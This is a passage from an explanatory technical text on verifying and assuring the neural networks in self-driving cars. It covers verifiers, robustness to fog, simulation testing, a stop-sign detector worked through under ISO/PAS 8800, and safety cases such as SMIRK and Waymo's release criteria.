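A better method keeps track of the shared input. For any z between −0.1 and 0.3, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.75z + 0.075. Replacing a with this line gives:

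output ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075 + x₂ = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.075 ≤ 0.65

This is closer, but still doesn't prove the property. Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is x₁, which is at most 0.6. If x₁ is smaller, the output is x₂, which is at most 0.5. The output never exceeds 0.6, so the answer is "yes". If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.55, the inputs 0.6 and 0.4 would have been a counterexample.

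### Exact solvers and bound propagation

Exact solvers split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU unit is on or off. Each unit that could be either doubles the number of possible cases, so 100 such units give up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can usually rule out most of these early, but not always. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether any permitted input can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete, and that the problem is already hard with one layer. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that showing no violation exists is coNP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

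Verification can be harder still for quantised networks, which store each number with few bits to save memory and computing. For some specifications, it is PSPACE-hard, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023). These results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

Bound propagation applies the straight-line method layer by layer. It is fast, especially on graphics processors, but its limits can be too loose to show whether the property holds. The strongest verifiers therefore calculate limits, split the cases that remain undecided, and calculate again.

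Engineers can also design a network to limit how quickly its output changes. If the output f changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input, a yes-or-no classifier can't change its answer within a distance of |f(x)| / K of the input x. For an ordinary deep network, the calculated K is often too large to be useful, because it is the product of the limits for all the layers. Twenty layers with a limit of 2 each give a K of about a million. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, kept every layer's limit at 1 and scaled this design to image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. A company can't apply the method to a detector it already has and would have to train a new one in this form.

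### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with very large ones. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, this answer stays the same for every change smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R measures the change to the whole image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 0.58 when colour values run from 0 to 1.

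The software estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) explains that accurate estimates need many samples, which makes the method slow. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, a camera that takes ten images a second would require 100,000 network runs a second. The guarantee also covers only the answer combined from the noisy copies (*Position*, 2025), so a car that saves time by running the original network once per image has no guarantee.

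### What current verifiers can handle

Every year, research teams enter their verifiers in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Many of those networks had only a few inputs. These are its results on some of the image networks:

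| Network | Image width in pixels | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 30 to 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 32 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, a large classifier from 2014 | 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers trained to be easy to verify | 32 to 64 | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

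VGG16 has 138 million parameters, so verifying a large network may be possible, but some of the 18 VGG16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The detector result is more relevant to driving, but the network is a much smaller version of a real detector, and a two-megapixel colour camera produces about 740 times as many numbers per image as the network takes as input. The property is also weak because it only requires at least one box to keep identifying the object. A network that also falsely detected a pedestrian in the next lane would pass.

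The traffic-sign networks were small, and the best recognised 96% of German signs correctly. But the winner found a counterexample in 36 of the 45 problems and proved none, so high accuracy on ordinary images evidently doesn't make a network robust.

Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this can reduce their accuracy. One such classifier was right on 83.5% of ordinary images when its training allowed for changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, but only 57.2% when the same design was trained to allow for changes of 8. A detector that gets about four in ten ordinary images wrong is unusable in a car, regardless of what can be proved about it.

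Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than any other entrant. But those problems are a poor test of whether a tool's proofs are correct, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the set, mostly left out problems with known counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall and had no recorded errors.

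Rounding also casts doubt on the results, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the order of the calculations can affect the result. Ladner and colleagues had to use a single version of the software that ran the networks, because a borderline counterexample could be valid in one version and invalid in another. A car's chip may round differently from any of these versions. One of the organisers' long-term goals is to require every "yes" to come with a proof that other software can check.

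### Why small pixel changes say little about fog

Fog changes nearly every pixel, and the total change is much larger than these proofs cover. Suppose light fog brightens each colour value in a 224-pixel-wide image by 0.1. The total change, measured as in randomised smoothing, is about 39, or 67 times the radius of 0.58 in the earlier example.

Engineers can't solve this by choosing a larger ε. A limit of 0.1 on each value allows changes of about 25 brightness levels, which would cover the light fog. But it would also allow images in which a man's coat is 25 levels brighter and the wall behind him 25 levels darker. If the coat was originally 50 levels darker than the wall, it would now blend into the wall, and no detector could pass.

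An unusual pedestrian is an even bigger problem, because a picture of a woman in a wheelchair differs from a picture of a man walking by much more than a slight alteration. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. Changing each pixel of a training image of a "1" by at most 0.2 was enough to make a network read it as an "8". An ordinary test image of a "1" was much further from the training image than that, so any region that a verifier could prove safe around the training image was too small to include the test image.

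In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to verify a more meaningful property of an Audi network that chose the next point for a car to drive towards. They trained a second network to recognise images in which the road bends right, and analysed only the final layers of the Audi network. They proved that the Audi network would never suggest steering far left on such a road, but could not prove the same for going straight on. The proof assumes that the second network recognises right-hand bends correctly. It also assumes that the values inside the Audi network stay within the range recorded on training images from one stretch of German motorway. A runtime monitor can check only the second assumption.

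### A proof that covers every strength of fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, replaced thousands of independent pixel changes with a single number. They used the CARLA simulator to produce a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same position, then blended them:

x(s) = x(clear) + s × (x(fog) − x(clear)), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

A verifier can then use bound propagation to calculate a limit on how far the steering changes across all values of s. This was also done for night and low sun, on a simulated highway and city road. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units and controlled only the steering, at a constant 20 mph.

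To decide how much steering error was acceptable, they calculated how far a steady error would move the car sideways:

y = v²T²Δ / 2L

Here v is the speed, T is how long the error lasts, Δ is the error in the steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. The car had 67 cm of space on either side. With T set to 1.85 seconds, a value fitted to the highway drives, the car could tolerate a steady steering error of about 0.84 degrees.

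The proofs and simulated drives agreed in ten of 12 combinations of network, road and bad visibility. In the other two, the simulated car stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier could not certify that it would. The proof allowed the fog to change strength at each of 133 positions along the road, while the simulator kept it constant. The proof therefore had to cover conditions that the simulator did not test, so the failure to certify was reasonable.

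For a network trained only in clear weather, the average steering error on the city road was 0.69 times the limit in full fog, but 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the conditions a test would normally cover. Their evidence only partly supports this, because the car left its lane in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit, and they haven't yet driven it at the intermediate strength. The verifier correctly did not certify the network, but it may not have identified the cause of the crash. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one may also differ from real thin fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

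### Searching for violations in simulation

These tools are well short of proving a property of a robotaxi's complete software, but engineers can still search for violations. They need a property of the whole vehicle, a program that generates scenes, a simulator, and an optimiser that uses the results to choose the next scene. If the vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from every object, its score in a scene is its smallest distance from any object minus 1 metre, and a negative score is a violation. If the car comes within 1.8 metres of a blue vehicle in one scene and 1.3 metres of a red one in another, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3 metres, so the optimiser tries more colours close to red. If the test returned only "pass" for both scenes, the results would not show which colour brought the car closer to a violation.

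*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes an early toolkit of this kind. In one experiment, a simulated car had to change lanes to get round a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The toolkit varied the positions and directions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. In the tests, the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

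Finding this fault did not require defining a traffic cone in pixels, and the counterexample shows engineers what to fix. Dreossi and colleagues also collect counterexamples in a table, look for shared features, and add similar images to the training data. Engineers then need to test the retrained network on different scenes, because it may pass the old ones only by having memorized them.

The search covers only what its designers let it vary. Even within those limits, a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists, because the optimiser may have searched the wrong regions.

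### From the simulator to the road

A simulated crash may result from a flaw in the simulator, and a real danger may never appear in simulation. Ghalan and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to imitate the simulator's fog with a standard formula. The formula accounted for about 85% of the variation in the road part of the foggy images, but the network's steering changed far more in the formula's fog than in the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula. The simulator's fog is also artificial, so the network might likewise steer differently in real fog. The researchers also left out rain, because the simulator draws it with random changes over time that their blending method can't represent.

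In Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests on a Volkswagen, even recordings from real sensors on a real street did not predict failures on the road well. A simulator also has to imitate the sensors, the light and the behaviour of other people.

Developers can measure the gap by recreating simulated scenes on a test track. They can recreate the crashes to check whether they are real, but they also need to recreate a random sample of the scenes that the car passed. If 20 such scenes produce two failures on the track, the simulator is missing dangers that recreating only the crashes would not reveal.

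### What tests without failures can establish

Suppose a detector finds the stopped car in each of 3,000 test approaches. Its true miss rate is probably not zero, since a detector that misses one car in 5,000 would pass such a test more than half the time. If p is the chance of a miss and the approaches are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

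p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 approaches without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is one in 1,000. A single miss in those 3,000 would raise the limit to about one in 630. To show a rate below one in a million, the company would need about three million approaches without a miss.

The approaches must also resemble those the car will meet in use. If all 3,000 were in dry weather, the result doesn't cover snow. They must be independent too, so 3,000 images from 100 approaches count as closer to 100 tests, which gives a limit of about 3%. The formula doesn't apply to scenes from an optimiser, even if none end in a crash, because the optimiser picks them for being difficult. If 40% of them end in a crash, the crash rate on the road could still be tiny.

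All of these results apply to only one version of the software. Bound propagation uses the network's exact internal numbers, which change with retraining. Seshia and colleagues therefore want verification either to allow for future changes in a learning system or to continue as the system changes. The property, the scene generator and the test track can be reused after an update, but the results may no longer hold. Ghalan and colleagues' calculations take a few minutes per case on one graphics processor, so a company could repeat them for every release, while repeating 3,000 approaches on a track would take far longer.

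A company may therefore want to count the old tests towards the new version, on the grounds that little has changed. It then has to show that the update made nothing worse. A better total score isn't enough, because the new version may still miss people whom the old one detected, such as wheelchair users.

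## A stop-sign detector from requirement to evidence

To show that an update made nothing worse, a company has to know how the network's score relates to what the car must do on the road. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this relationship for a network that finds stop signs in camera images. The British standards body BSI published the example to show carmakers how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI safety in road vehicles. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same detector to explain a general assurance method.

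The detector is only an illustration. Hawkins describes a single round of development, leaves out some of the document's requirements, and assumes that engineers deal with hardware faults elsewhere.

### From missed signs to a score

The software first cleans up each camera image, and may reject one that is too dark or noisy. The network then draws a box round each sign and labels its type. A database combines these results with information from other sources, and the decision software uses it to determine when to brake.

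Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that engineers could set this number by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Together with the number of stop signs the car will pass, it gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. Engineers then consider how many images the camera takes of each sign, how many detections the decision software needs, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. They end up with three safety requirements, which they turn into two that developers can test on a network:

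| Purpose | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Safety: missed signs | Detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres |
| Safety: false signs | Report a stop sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames |
| Safety: position | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Network: performance | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
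| Network: robustness | Keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage |

The wording of the requirement on false detections comes from Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues. In the BSI version, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this would allow a detector that reports nonexistent stop signs in 98% of frames.

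Mean average precision (mAP) combines two measures. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported signs that are real. If developers lower the confidence needed to report a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

average precision = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, and it counts as zero at any recall that the detector never reaches. The "mean" is an average over types of object, but in this case there is only one type. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, measured by intersection over union (IoU):

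IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one box covers

Someone has to choose the minimum overlap in advance, as Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. One benchmark they cite uses 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. Hawkins gives no figure for stop signs.

The developers in the example have about 52,000 images of 43 types of German traffic sign. They start from a network that an autonomous truck used, train many versions, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team prepare a separate set of verification images, with extra examples of difficult conditions. A tool called DeepCert then shows that the chosen network keeps its mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5, on a scale where 0 is a clear image and 1 is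 a blank one.

Hawkins did not publish any of the calculations below, which test how well each step supports the next.

### Missed frames and missed signs

Suppose the car travels at a steady 50 km/h and its camera takes ten images a second. The camera takes about 58 images of a stop sign over the last 80 metres, so a detector that finds the sign in 95% of them misses it in about three. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in a given run of ten images is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

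But all 58 images show the same sign, so the misses may be linked, as they can be for an unusual vehicle. If all the misses come from the 1 in 20 signs that are too damaged for the detector to recognise, the chance of ten misses in a row is 5%. A car that passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles would then fail to detect ten of those signs at all, on average.

The cause of the misses determines which figure is closer. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but not errors caused by how an object's surface reflects light, because the surface stays the same throughout the approach. Damage to a sign also lasts for the whole approach.

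Here too, the result depends on the wording of the requirement. Hawkins's requirement reads most naturally as an average over all frames, which the detector in this example meets. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues write "any stop sign", which could mean 95% of the frames of each sign, and the detector would fail that requirement.

Piazzoni and colleagues showed in simulation why runs of misses matter. They gave the driving software Apollo perfect information about the vehicle ahead, then removed that vehicle from some frames. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

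A requirement can limit such gaps directly. In their safety case for a simulated emergency-braking system, Borg and colleagues require that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector misses each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. The detector that misses one stop sign in 20 in every frame would fail a similar requirement for stop signs.

The distance of 80 metres also depends on the car's top speed and worst-case braking, which Hawkins does not specify. With a response time of 1 second and braking of 4 m/s², a car travelling at up to about 78 km/h can stop within 80 metres. At 60 mph (97 km/h), the limit on many British country roads, it needs about 117 metres.

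### What a score of 0.90 guarantees

Average precision can't be higher than the detector's highest recall, so a score of 0.90 guarantees that the detector can find at least 90% of the signs in the test images. The safety requirement is 95%, so a detector can pass the test for the network and still fail the requirement the test is meant to represent.

The score can also rise while the detector gets worse at finding signs. Suppose, for simplicity, that each version's precision is the same at every recall it reaches:

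| | Signs found | Reported signs that are real | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 98% | 92% | 0.90 |
| Retrained version | 91% | 100% | 0.91 |

Retraining has raised the mAP slightly but increased the share of missed signs from 2% to 9%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the car would respond to a false sign, which the mAP doesn't reflect. Hawkins warns that developers need to understand how the separate measures combine. Developers could at least report missed signs, false signs and position errors separately alongside the mAP, which would take almost no extra work.

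The link between overlap and position is even weaker. Hawkins asks developers to calculate distances from the images and show that a box that fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. Developers need to show the converse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 metres from its true position counts as an error in the score.

That is hard to show if the car judges a sign's distance by its apparent size. Suppose a sign is 80 metres away and the detector's box is centred correctly but 10% too small in both directions. Its IoU with the true box is 0.81, which would pass both thresholds that Piazzoni and colleagues mention. But the car would place the sign about 89 metres away, an error of 9 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres for a sign 80 metres away, the box would need an IoU of about 0.97. A map or another sensor might correct the mistake, but then the evidence has to cover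 it too.

### 1,728 combinations of conditions

The robustness requirement lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants images of every viable combination, but 52,000 images of 43 types of sign average only about 1,200 per type.

If the sun is the only source of glare, the 432 combinations of glare and darkness are impossible. That leaves 1,296, still more than the number of images. One image per combination would also prove very little. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of signs in a given combination, developers need 59 independent images without a miss. For all 1,728 combinations, that is about 102,000 images of stop signs alone.

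The 1,200 images are probably much less varied than their number suggests. Hawkins doesn't name the dataset, but its size and number of types match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer*. That benchmark has 51,840 images, 30 of each physical sign, so it contains 1,728 signs, or about 40 of each type on average. (The number of combinations is also 1,728, but only by coincidence.) All 30 images of a sign show the same damage in much the same weather. Stallkamp and colleagues also filmed only in daytime, while a third of the combinations are dark.

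Repeated images of the same sign also make it easy to accidentally test a detector on signs it was trained on. The developers in Hawkins's example set aside 20% of the images of each type for internal testing. If they chose these images at random, virtually every sign in the test would also appear in the training data. Stallkamp and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the images of a sign in the same set. Hawkins doesn't specify how the developers divided their images, though the separate verification set gives some protection.

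If the images do come from this benchmark, they are also unsuitable for training a detector. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which publishes the benchmark, each image shows a single sign with a narrow border. Such images can be used to train a network to classify signs but not to find them in a street scene. The institute's separate benchmark for finding signs, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has only 900 images.

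Hawkins's developers fill gaps with synthetic images. They use simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and check a random sample of the AI's images. This lets them cover every combination, but a detector that works in generated rain may not work in real rain. Using the same generator for the verification images would hide the difference.

The car in the example drives in Britain. The developers remove German signs that British roads don't have, but British signs that Germany lacks, such as a 40 mph limit, are still missing. The gap matters less for stop signs, which look much the same in both countries. However, stop signs normally stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain, and a network can learn where to expect them. The developers argue that the German camera was similar enough to the car's because it performed comparably and its images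 had the same resolution.

### Haze and fog

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, add haze to an image by blending every pixel with a single colour:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original pixel, C is the colour of the haze and ε is the haze level. When ε is 0.5, the image has half its original contrast.

Hawkins calls the chosen network "Model 3b" and describes it as a version of the YOLO object detector. In *DeepCert*, however, model 3B is a small network that distinguishes seven German speed limits in images 32 pixels wide. It doesn't draw boxes, its training set has no stop signs, and it is scored on accuracy rather than mAP. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues label their version of the haze graph an "illustrative example". The graph therefore shows what a robustness result could look like, but it is not good evidence that any stop-sign detector has achieved one.

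DeepCert can work by testing or by proof. In testing, it tries a haze level of 0.5, then moves up or down in ever smaller steps to find where the network's answer becomes wrong. This search assumes that a network which fails at one level also fails at every higher level, but Paterson, Wu and colleagues found an ordinary photograph that one network misclassified at 0.07, classified correctly again at 0.18, and misclassified again at 0.365. Testing found only the failure at 0.365, while a proof tool that covers every level up to a limit found the one at 0.07.

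For traffic signs, they ran the proof tool on 30 images with each of their two smallest networks, which had accuracies of 82% and 85%. The tool's results matched the test results every time. They tested the larger model 3B but did not run the proof tool on it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that proving a detector's bounding boxes stay accurate needs a different method.

A network can also score well in haze by accident. The two most accurate networks in *DeepCert* recognised one of the seven speed limits in haze of any thickness, because they classified a completely blank image as that limit.

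Even a genuine result at 0.5 would need translating into real fog, where the haze level depends on distance. For a flat sign at distance d, a standard model of fog gives the same formula with ε = 1 − e^(−αd), where a larger α means thicker fog. If visibility is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, then:

| Visibility | Haze level of a sign 80 metres away | Distance at which the level falls to 0.5 |
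|---|---|---|
| 350 metres | 0.50 | 80 metres |
| 200 metres | 0.70 | 46 metres |
| 100 metres | 0.91 | 23 metres |

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the result would cover only signs within 23 metres. With the response time and braking used above, a car would have to slow to about 37 km/h to stop in that distance. Hawkins's table lists "high" fog without defining it, so it is unclear whether 0.5 is enough. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues say developers may argue that the network is robust if 0.5 is above the fog level expected in normal operation. If it isn't, Hawkins suggests restricting the car to lighter fog, which would change its ODD.

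Hawkins also wants the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Testing this requires results for people in the same fog, as well as the graph of the network's score. Stallkamp and colleagues found that the best networks outperformed people on the German signs, but those images came from ordinary daytime driving. An experiment like Hu and colleagues' with frosted pictures could compare people and networks in fog.

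### Which statements the example verifies

Taking the example on its own terms, as if the graph were a real result for the stop-sign detector, its main statements have the following support:

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The network has an mAP of at least 0.90 on the verification images, up to a haze level of 0.5 | Verified by test |
| The labelled boxes are accurate | Verified on a random sample |
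| The network keeps its score in rain, glare and darkness, and with damaged or hidden signs | Required, but Hawkins reports no results |
| Detecting signs in 95% of frames keeps missed signs to a tolerable number | Argument, without the number |
| An mAP of 0.90 meets the three safety requirements | Argument, and false in general for missed signs and position |
| German and synthetic images represent British roads | Argument, with some checks on the data |
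| Synthetic haze up to 0.5 covers the fog that the car will meet | Argument |

The verified statements are all about images and labels. Every step from those statements to a car on a British road depends on argument, and the step from mAP to the safety requirements needs repair before anyone relies on it. An outsider can find that fault only because Hawkins wrote the steps down. A company that published only the score of 0.90 would give its critics much less to examine.

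The car may also run a slightly different network from the one the developers verified. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an onboard computer that needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's internal numbers less precisely. The developers then have to repeat the verification on that computer, because the lower precision could push a network that had only just reached 0.90 below that figure.

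## Assurance: the argument that the vehicle is safe enough

Suppose the developers of the stop-sign detector retest it on the car's own computer and it scores 0.91, so they have verified that it meets the requirement of 0.90. The manager who decides whether the car may carry passengers still needs to know whether 0.90 was the right requirement, whether the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive, and whether the assumptions behind the tests, such as the car's top speed, are correct. Even if the answer to all three is yes, the car will miss some signs, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

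Assurance has to resolve these questions, which verification leaves open. Tesla's rolling-stop function would probably have passed a test against its seven conditions, but the company still had to disable it.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers usually set out this reasoning in a safety case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three basic parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also needs a context, the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or an argument might fail.

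Here is a short safety case for an imaginary driverless shuttle at a hospital:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe for people in its path |
| Context | One loop of the hospital grounds, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h |
| Argument | The shuttle detects anyone in its path from at least 20 metres away and can stop in less than that |
| Evidence | It detected the person in all 3,000 test approaches, and its brakes reached 4 m/s² on a dry track |

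With a response time of 1 second, the shuttle needs about 9.4 metres to stop, so the safety margin looks comfortable. A reviewer then looks for defeaters. Wet leaves might halve the braking, but the shuttle would still stop in 13.3 metres, and a braking test on wet leaves could settle this doubt. If nobody in the 3,000 approaches used a wheelchair, calculation can't settle the doubt about wheelchair users, and the developers need more tests.

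A visitor might also step out from behind a parked ambulance 5 metres ahead. The shuttle can't detect her from 20 metres away, so the argument fails. The developers could limit the shuttle to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, since it can stop from that speed in about 3.7 metres. This would change how the shuttle drives as well as the document.

The remaining risk may be too high. Even if the approaches were independent and realistic, 3,000 successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to one in 1,000. At that rate, a shuttle that approaches 500 people a day could miss one every two days. Most of the people it missed would probably step aside, but the hospital would need evidence for that too.

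### UL 4600 and AMLAS

The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, in 2020. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the original drafting. The standard requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, covering maintenance, the company's safety culture and the people around the vehicle as well as the driving software. Someone independent must assess the case.

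UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds during use. For example, the hospital could record how often its shuttle first detects a person less than 20 metres away. A rising count would warn the operator before anyone was hurt.

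AMLAS, from the University of York, covers only the learned component. It is the general method that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues illustrate with the stop-sign detector. As Borg and colleagues describe it, developers work through six stages:

1. They define the component's role in the larger system and the scope of its safety case.
2. They derive safety requirements for the component.
3. They specify and collect the data.
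4. They train the network and test it internally.
5. They verify it on data that had no influence on the training.
6. They install it in the full system and test the result.

Each stage ends with an argument, and the whole process produces 34 documents, datasets and other items. The stages are not strictly sequential, because developers may have to return to the data or the requirements after a failure in testing.

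*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that AMLAS relies mostly on manual work and concentrates on development. AMLAS includes some monitoring after release, but it doesn't fully deal with systems that learn or adapt during use.

### SMIRK, a safety case that outsiders can check

Most companies keep their safety cases private, but Borg and colleagues have published the code, 185 gigabytes of data and complete safety argument for SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, SMIRK brakes unless a runtime monitor rejects the detection because it does not resemble the training data.

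The top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Missing a pedestrian can obviously kill. Braking for nothing can also kill, and the team judged it harder for the driver to counteract. These were the results on the verification images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
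| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row is inconsistent with that conclusion. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while their results table uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its monitor meets the 3% limit but exceeds the 1% limit.

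The monitor also caused a problem that doesn't show in the averages. The detector alone produced too many false detections to meet the requirement, so the system needed the monitor. But the monitor rejected actual pedestrians too, which raised the number missed within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All of the additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were of one figure, a male construction worker.

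The development data contained only three human figures, all in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated the construction worker as unfamiliar. If the nearby images of adults were evenly divided between him and the only other adult, a businesswoman, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of images within 50 metres. This exceeds the 7% limit, although the average of 3.2% is well below it. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group, but this is true mainly at long distances.

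In simulated driving, the complete SMIRK system started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 m/s, and braking hardly slowed the car before impact. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in the remaining 13 scenarios.

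These results apply only to an empty country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Borg and colleagues did not design SMIRK for people sitting or lying on the road, so its safety case doesn't cover a woman in a wheelchair. With the monitor on, SMIRK missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor doesn't work reliably at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

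Accountability was another difficulty. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. This is understandable for a research demonstration, but in a safety case for a real car, somebody has to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

### Waymo's approach to releasing software

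Waymo's stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, the same phrase ISO 26262 uses. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company sort hazards into three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour in traffic, and the operation of the service. Before a release, Waymo predicts whether the remaining risk is acceptable, then checks the prediction against experience on the road. The company also assesses the credibility of the case itself, both its reasoning and its evidence.

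*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), also by Favarò and colleagues, turns this approach into criteria for approving a new software release and discusses who should make the decision. The criteria don't depend on a particular technology, so other companies could use them. But the two papers describe a method without giving the full evidence for a particular release, so an outsider can't use them to decide whether that release is safe.

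The school-bus violations show why the checks after release matter. They were a defeater for any claim that Waymo's cars reliably waited for school buses. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin was a fault in the operation of the service, so a company that checked only driving behaviour could have missed it.

### Models that take instructions and give reasons

Some newer driving systems take instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model combines camera images with text and produces driving commands, often with a written explanation. A passenger can therefore tell the car to do something dangerous, which is a hazard that older safety cases don't cover.

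*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two patterns, or reusable outlines, for arguing that such a system handles instructions safely. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions in each of a list of situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The other is for arguing that it accepts safe instructions. Both are necessary, since a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern. Whether an instruction is safe also depends on the context. "Reverse" is reasonable in an empty car park but not when a child is standing behind the car.

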